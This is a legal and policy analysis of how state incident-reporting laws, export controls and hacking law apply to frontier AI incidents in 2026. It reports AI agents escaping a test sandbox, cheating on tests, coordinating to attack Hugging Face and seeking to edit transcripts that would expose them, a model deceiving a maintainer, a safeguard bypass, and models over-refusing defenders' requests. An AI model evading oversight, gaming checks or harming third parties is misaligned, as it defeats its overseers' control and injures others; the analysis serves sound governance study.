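4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This counts only if nobody was running an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

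A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

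Three of the four kinds require an injury or harm on an enormous scale. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would have to report it under the weights clause only if someone was injured. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars, so only the deception clause could apply.

### Did OpenAI's models meet the deception clause?

The clause requires an incident to meet all of its elements. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident may meet some of them but quite possibly not all.

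The first difficulty is the word "deceptive". The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which arguably deceived the company, but another reading is that they simply used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A developer's lawyer could also argue that the deception has to be a way of subverting the controls. The agents certainly subverted a control when they left the sandbox, but they did it by exploiting a software flaw, which doesn't require deceiving anyone.

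SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to an evaluation designed "to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to get around its controls. Arnold and Llerena also read it this narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to find out how well the models could exploit security flaws inside a sandbox, not whether they would trick the company and leave. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore incorrectly states that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

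KQED describes another test that comes much closer to qualifying for the exclusion. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found a route to the wider internet. The exclusion might cover the breakout, since the researcher had asked for it, but it is less likely to cover the route to the internet. The exclusion appears only in the deception clause, so if a model killed someone during a test, the developer would have to report it whatever the test was for.

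Arnold and Llerena think the last element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk of catastrophe a little, and a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of 50 casualties. Their reading may be slightly too generous to the developer. The clause requires evidence of greater risk, not of harm, and the statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did both in the same week. A state attorney general could reasonably argue that this was enough, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably disagree, and the company decides first whether to report.

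Most of the year's other incidents fit these laws even less well. Where a testing firm had left the internet connection open by mistake, the models had no barrier to subvert. In the British government's test, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, but the deception was aimed at the maintainer, not Anthropic.

Even if the clause did apply, California gives developers a long time to report. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to tell the state, two weeks after it told the public. The 72-hour deadline in the newer laws would help more, especially if it applied to warning signs such as the hijacked internal service, which OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July, three days before the agents reached the open internet.

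### What the laws ask about internal use

State laws address internal use better than any federal measure does. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must then follow its own framework or face a fine. The state's attorney general could therefore pursue a company whose sandbox fell short of its published commitments, even if the escape itself was not reportable. There would be little to enforce, however, if the company had committed to little in its framework.

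Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. In California the developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it. The word "any" is a weakness because the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. As Arnold and Llerena point out, if a company only has to report the assessments it does, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

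The states also have few ways to check the reports they receive. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers could matter a good deal, because SB 53 protects employees who work on safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Someone who saw the alerts at OpenAI in June might have qualified for this protection.

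From 2028, Illinois's auditors will check companies more systematically. They will have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But they will audit compliance with the law's requirements and the company's own framework, so if the framework doesn't specify how to isolate a hacking test, an auditor could approve a company with a weak sandbox.

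### What a state could do with a report

A report can be very short. California's form must include the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

According to Arnold and Llerena, such a report could leave out how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier incidents. The last two were among the most important facts about the Hugging Face incident, and the public learned them because OpenAI chose to publish them.

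The laws also limit how states can share what developers report. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government, but their sharing clauses do not mention the summaries about internal use. Both states must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This seems backwards, because the summaries are more likely than the incident reports to describe a danger before anyone is hurt. New York's office may pass both kinds of document to other government bodies. None of the three sharing clauses mentions private companies, so a state that received a report about an attack on Hugging Face would have no clear authority to send it to the company. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

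These laws also don't let the agencies that receive reports end a test or inspect a sandbox. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. But the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. An attorney general can use other state laws to investigate, but only after suspecting a violation.

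### How the reporting rules could improve

Arnold and Llerena want the laws to require developers to report the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would also have to report other events that surprise them, reveal advanced hacking or biological abilities, or expose a security failure. The focus of the laws would move from released models to unreleased ones. Agencies could adjust the details by rule and investigate incomplete reports.

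New York's office can already write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring more information after an incident. But a rule can't easily change the statute's definition of an incident, so the office may still not receive reports of escapes that fall outside that definition.

One objection to a broader definition is that it would produce too many reports. A working group that Newsom convened warned about this in June 2025. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes the group's concern that "adverse events" are hard to define and that governments might lack the resources to monitor reports. The concern is fair, because every model in UK AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and no agency could usefully read about every attempt. Requiring reports only for events that staff can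 observe, such as an agent reaching a network or an account that its developer had not authorised, would produce far fewer reports and avoid disputes about what the model intended.

Reporting also takes time, and during an attack the engineers who would write the report may be needed to stop the attack. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a brief notice first and the details later, and would collect less urgent information in periodic reports, which should keep the burden modest. Confidentiality is harder, because a detailed account of an escape could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but a report that nobody else may read is of little use. Arnold and Llerena favour clear confidentiality rules and information sharing among agencies and allied governments. European reporting duties may soon give officials in Brussels information that Americans would also want.

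The most serious objection is that companies might test less rigorously if finding a problem meant having to report it. In response, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum standards for assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking for problems, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Anonymity would work well for near misses but not for an actual break-in, because the victim urgently needs to know whose agents are responsible.

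### How California defends and revises its law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the Hugging Face incident that he still considers the law strong, though he said the work was not finished. He defends it partly on political grounds. Newsom had vetoed his tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Wiener says he worked with the governor on one that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". This is a reasonable defence of passing the law, since without SB 53 California would have had no reporting system to improve and New York and Illinois would have had no model to copy. But it does little to justify the law's definition of an incident.

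In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. They call it a critical first step. They find that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will make many of these choices.

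The study's description of SB 53's approach is somewhat too favorable. The law relies heavily on trusting companies, and its text gives the state no right to inspect a company or test a model, so most of the verification does not yet exist.

California has started to consider stronger measures. On 18 September, Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The plans are to cover mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The state released its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting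 even stronger*, 2026). Turning them into law will take longer. California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster one generally needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026).

### How far a state can reach on national security

States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, even when much of the effect is in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law on how farmers keep pigs, although most of the farms were outside California. A requirement to report dangerous incidents looks like ordinary safety regulation of this kind.

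State disclosure laws are more open to challenge when they affect foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The law only required disclosure, but it interfered with the president's approach to settling claims through diplomacy. A state law that demanded details of a model's role in intelligence work, or set terms for sharing them with foreign governments, could be struck down for the same reason.

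SB 53 mostly avoids such a conflict by deferring to the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the NSA tested a model under a contract that prohibited disclosure, the developer could have a good argument for not reporting an escape to California.

Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the expertise, money and political legitimacy to handle national security risks, and that the federal government will take over when a serious one appears, as it did with Mythos. California's Office of Emergency Services is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, but it could be the first public body to hear about an escape, which is a good reason to let it pass on everything it receives.

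### Could Washington override the state laws?

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Congress had not passed a law preempting these three acts by late November 2026. The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without such a law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its attempts.

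In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

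EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law. But the government can ask a court to strike one down, and the threat of a lawsuit can be effective by itself. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice.

Congress could override the state reporting requirements. In a June draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On 19 November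 Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

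## Can export controls stop a dangerous model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge out of foreign hands, to force a developer to take two frontier models offline within hours. No state can do that under the new reporting laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs these controls, can act in an afternoon without asking a judge. But its power depends on an export, and an AI system can escape and do a lot of damage without anyone exporting anything.

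### How export controls work

Congress provided the legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2021), covers commodities, software and technology, and defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". BIS keeps a list of the items it controls. Many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or other dangerous ones. An exporter looks up its product on the list, checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications.

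Under the act, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the rules treat it as a shipment to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a colleague who is a foreign person from France, the company has exported the design to France.

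The control list changes slowly, but BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

The regulations exempt published technology and software, meaning anything that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exemption to the free-speech values of the First Amendment.

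A company that receives a letter has few ways to challenge it. The U.S. Code exempts most BIS actions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. The company can still argue that BIS exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, but it can't make the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily.

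A wilful violation of export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines, demand records, subpoena witnesses and ban a company from exporting. So, like the FTC, BIS has some version of four of the five oversight powers, and it can use them much faster. It relies on CAISI to test models. However, all four of its powers are tied to exports.

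### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend networks. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

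Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday evening. It required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order.

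In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

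Commerce relaxed the order two weeks later. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who its users were and many of them defended critical infrastructure.

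On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic no longer needed permission to send either one abroad or release it to foreigners in the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice when someone finds a significant way around those safeguards, and computing power for government tests. It presents these as its own commitments, but it made them while the government was deciding whether Anthropic could sell its newest product.

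### How serious was the danger?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the very different accounts given by the government and Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused.

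Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, one of them Chinese, could identify the same flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit.

Anthropic has an interest in this account, but it is specific enough for outsiders to check, and officials have not backed theirs with similar detail. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought the product was safer than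 the order implied. Officials may have had classified reasons, and a mistake would be understandable in a hurried decision about a three-day-old model, but the public evidence favors Anthropic.

Some critics also doubted the government's motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to using export controls selectively against a disfavoured firm. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export-control order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove retaliation, but without a published standard the department could not easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

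### Does using a model count as an export?

Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, and both have problems. One was a regulation on military intelligence. Officials feared that spies in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. That fear is reasonable for a model that is very good at hacking. But the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, and the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's lawyers call this unprecedented.

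The other ground was a provision on emerging technologies in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under it, several agencies identify a technology together, with a period for public comment, and Commerce then controls it. Commerce can use interim controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had no interagency review and did not need one. He may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but this provision allows interim controls only on technology that the agencies have identified.

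The bigger difficulty is that a customer never receives the model. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it also thought BIS lacked this power.

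The government could reply that access to a model leaks technology, because a foreign laboratory can distil the model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

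Rozenshtein, who considers the order's legal basis plausible, also suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. This seems the better theory when safeguards have failed. But it would support controlling only those answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore have to obey a legally doubtful order or risk criminal penalties, and it will almost certainly obey.

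### What Congress asked

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, while both models were offline. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains their twelve questions, which covered the evidence behind the order and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether other models with the same abilities, including ones with published weights, were still available.

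By the time five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly cited that incident as a reason for the government not to be passive. Their letter, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), put nine questions to the administration:

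1. What public process and standards decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
2. Which laws will the administration use, and will it again restrict foreigners inside the United States?
3. Which agencies and officials make the decisions?
4. Can independent experts take part in setting the tests?
5. How can a company present evidence, fix a problem or appeal?
6. What leads officials to impose, narrow or lift a restriction, and how do they tell an isolated bypass from a dangerous ability?
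7. What authority do officials have when they ask for changes to a model, perhaps with the threat of an export control behind the request?
8. How will they avoid cutting off American customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no threat?
9. Could their approach push customers towards Chinese models?

The seventh question is especially good, because it covers the informal bargaining that a court is least likely to see.

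The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. That deadline passed in early September. The framework for reviewing models, which would have answered several of their questions, was still unpublished. Kessler had partly answered the second question in July, when he said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models and pointed to the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

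### The earlier attempt to control hacking tools

BIS had tried to control a hacking capability before, and it took more than eight years to get a workable rule into force. The effort began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. The United States and Russia belong to it, but China does not. Members agree on common lists by consensus, and each country applies them through its own law.

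In December 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software". European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the members wanted to control that trade. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. Because security researchers handle such code every day, the members left the code itself off the list. They controlled the tools for generating, operating or delivering it, and the technology for developing it.

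In May 2015, BIS proposed a rule to apply the entry in the United States. Companies would have needed a licence to export the listed tools to any country except Canada, and BIS generally planned to refuse licences for tools that could use zero-day flaws. Security researchers and technology companies objected strongly.

Their main objection was that defenders do the same things as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how to exploit it so that the company can fix it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks with the tools that criminals use. Under the deemed export rule, a security team with foreign members might also have needed a licence to discuss an attack internally. Google warned that it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.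 In 2015, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the entry was difficult to comply with.

BIS never finalised the draft, and the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of technology for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. They also replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control", so that the entry would cover fewer ordinary security products.

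BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. It still requires licences for the listed tools, but with a broad exception for legitimate cybersecurity work. The exception excludes embargoed countries and many customers in countries such as China and Russia, especially government ones. It also excludes any sale where the exporter has reason to know the buyer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

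The final rule is better than the draft because it depends mostly on who will receive the tool and what they will do with it. A criminal and someone testing a bank's defences can use the same tool. They can also use the same AI model to find software flaws, and a frontier model has thousands of other uses. The Wassenaar entry covers tools "specially designed or modified" for intrusion software, so it probably misses a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. A version trained specifically to hack would fit the entry better.

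In June the Commerce Department made much the same mistake as in 2015. It cut off everyone, including people who defend networks, and then let named defenders back in, though it did at least correct the mistake in two weeks. Such restrictions can also hurt defenders during an attack. The five senators point out that Hugging Face had to investigate the July intrusion with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. The American developers' own safeguards caused those refusals, but government pressure encourages companies to tighten their safeguards, as the new filter on Fable 5 shows.

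### What an export order would miss

Export controls would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing its models on its own computers, and a test run by American staff in the United States involves no export for BIS to license. BIS could have sent a letter barring foreign employees from the prototype if it had known the prototype existed, but the American staff could have continued without them. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Their absence would matter if the problem were a leaking sandbox, for example.

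The attack itself is a slightly harder case. If an escaped agent sends malicious code from the United States to a server abroad, that sounds like an export. But the model's weights have not moved, and the Wassenaar entry deliberately leaves out intrusion software itself. Even if government lawyers found another legal theory, it would help them punish the developer afterwards rather than stop the agent.

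Export law is a much better fit if the weights leave the country. A model that copied itself to a foreign server, or a thief who copied it there, would be sending the technology itself abroad. BIS could require a licence for the weights and set security conditions for granting one. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, before companies had to comply.

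BIS could quickly control weights again by using 0Y521, its temporary category for items without a permanent entry on the list. In January 2020 it used the category for AI software that analyses satellite images. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest using it for frontier models, with published technical thresholds. This would be much better than private letters because every developer could see whether its model was covered.

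Export controls would not work for weights that a developer has already published. Published technology is exempt, and even if it were not, a licence requirement could not recall the copies. The Harvard essay suggests that the exemption might have protected Fable 5 because the product was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic sold access to the model and never gave out the model itself. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the argument that customers receive nothing that the law could call an export.

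It is less clear whether BIS could stop an American company from publishing weights. In 1999 a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and ruled against the export rules that restricted it, but the court withdrew the opinion before it became settled law. A Chinese company that publishes weights from China is mostly beyond the reach of BIS. It is unclear whether Beijing would stop such a company, though China proposed its own AI export controls in October.

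### Is a fast power worth the uncertainty?

Speed is the best argument for using export controls. Officials who think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities can sensibly stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later, as an export lawyer contends in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Anthropic's models were offline within hours. No other federal agency could plausibly have given a private developer a binding order that quickly. Export-control law also already exists, while Congress is still arguing about a better law.

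But BIS can act quickly only when somebody tells it about the danger, so its power to stop a model is much less useful without a duty to report. In June, BIS heard about the bypass because Amazon's report reached the government. In July, even OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack in time.

The June order also fell short of the standards in the export control act. Congress required the system to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and the order was timely but not transparent or predictable. Congress also warned in the act that controls by one country are generally less effective on items that are widely available abroad. If Anthropic's tests are right, the abilities described in the Amazon report were already available from a Chinese model.

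The senators' worry about Chinese competition is reasonable, but their evidence is thin. They note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order. That reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior, and few businesses could have moved their software to another model in 18 days. The risk is more serious in the long run. A German bank might hesitate to build its systems on a model that the US government can switch off on a Friday evening, and instead run a Chinese model with published weights on its own machines.

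Anthropic, which lost the most from the order, still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Kessler seems less keen on writing rules. He told a Republican congressman who asked about the agency's policies that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

BIS could adopt clearer rules and still act quickly. It could publish the abilities and safeguard failures that would justify a letter, keep the power to send one immediately, and let the company present evidence within a few days. It could also give known defenders access from the start, as the 2021 rule on hacking tools does. These changes would answer most of the complaints about June. BIS would still need new legislation, such as the AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress, to shut down a dangerous test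 inside an American company.

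## Can criminal law and lawsuits do the job without a new regulator?

The threat of prosecution and lawsuits probably doesn't make developers careful enough for the United States to do without a special regulator for AI systems that escape. A developer whose AI system breaks into another company may already have to answer for it under ordinary law. Prosecutors can charge people with hacking, and victims can sue over a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. However, the main federal hacking law requires an intention that nobody at OpenAI seems to have had. Civil suits have better prospects, but they usually start after the damage.

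### The case against a special regulator

The case for relying on criminal law and lawsuits begins with the claim that the Hugging Face incident was an ordinary security failure. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and then presented the incident as evidence of its models' capabilities. Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that promotes an industry by accepting its grandest claims. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to emphasize its model's abilities over its own security mistakes. Klonick does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

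Klonick worries that hype leads lawmakers to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. She argues that a kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful, and would not make a careless company build a better sandbox. She also says bad rules are hard to remove, citing the cookie notice, which websites still show although few people think it works.

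Existing law also has some advantages over a regulator. Hacking and tort law apply to any developer, whatever its revenue or the computing power behind its model, and they cover models that are never released. Most AI laws have gaps in these areas. Existing law also doesn't need a regulator to decide in advance how to build a sandbox. The developer, which knows the most about its own tests, decides and is liable for its mistakes.

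Klonick herself doesn't go this far. She finds "no clear liability" for the July incident and wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and rules on liability to third parties. Somebody would have to receive the reports and check the audits, so her proposals require a public body, though perhaps not a new one.

David Hoffman, a professor at Duke University, also rejects the "rogue AI" story in a guest post (Hoffman, in *A Call for AI Accountability*). He calls the incident a failure of governance and concludes that frontier testing needs outside oversight, mandatory reporting and more accountability than a company's own review board can provide, according to Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*. Hoffman's conclusion is the stronger one. Governments regulate airlines and banks largely because ordinary companies cut corners, so the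 fact that a failure was ordinary is a poor argument against a regulator.

The incident was also less ordinary than Klonick suggests. In the podcast *Legal and Policy Ramifications of the OpenAI-Hugging Face Postmortems* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), Peter Salib of the University of Houston points out that an aeroplane does not try to cheat on its safety inspection. OpenAI's agents did try to cheat. Around 1,200 of them posted on a shared message board, about 700 joined the attack, and some looked for ways to edit the transcripts that could expose them. Closing one gap helps less when hundreds of agents are looking for others.

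### Did anyone commit a federal crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and it has separate offences for damaging computers. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

Most of the elements are easy to prove here. The agents entered Hugging Face's private systems without permission and took information. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* reports that Hugging Face then had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its credentials and hire forensic specialists. It also notes that prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with 13 felonies for downloading academic articles in bulk.

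Intention is much harder to prove. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr think a case based on recklessness is plausible, because OpenAI switched off safeguards while the sandbox still had a link to the outside (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). The provision they rely on punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". But recklessness is enough only for the damage element. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access, and a badly designed test doesn't prove that.

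The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite fit OpenAI's case poorly, because both defendants meant to access other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep its agents out of them. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. He did not mean to damage them and did not direct each copy, but he intended the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car and damaged the car by accident.

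One could look for intent in the model instead. *Above the Law* cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how an actor functions, not what it experiences. By that standard, the agents plainly meant to get into Hugging Face. But the CFAA punishes only people and companies, so a court would have to attribute the model's intent to OpenAI, which no court has done in a criminal case.

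When prosecutors cannot prove that a defendant knew something, they can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, suggests that ignored warnings and disabled controls could make a prosecution easier. OpenAI had plenty of both, and it resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. That looks careless, perhaps very careless, but the public evidence does not show that anyone expected a break-in at another company and chose not to look.

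The next case could be easier to prosecute if engineers see their agents inside someone else's servers and let the test continue because the results are interesting. They could hardly claim that the access was unintended.

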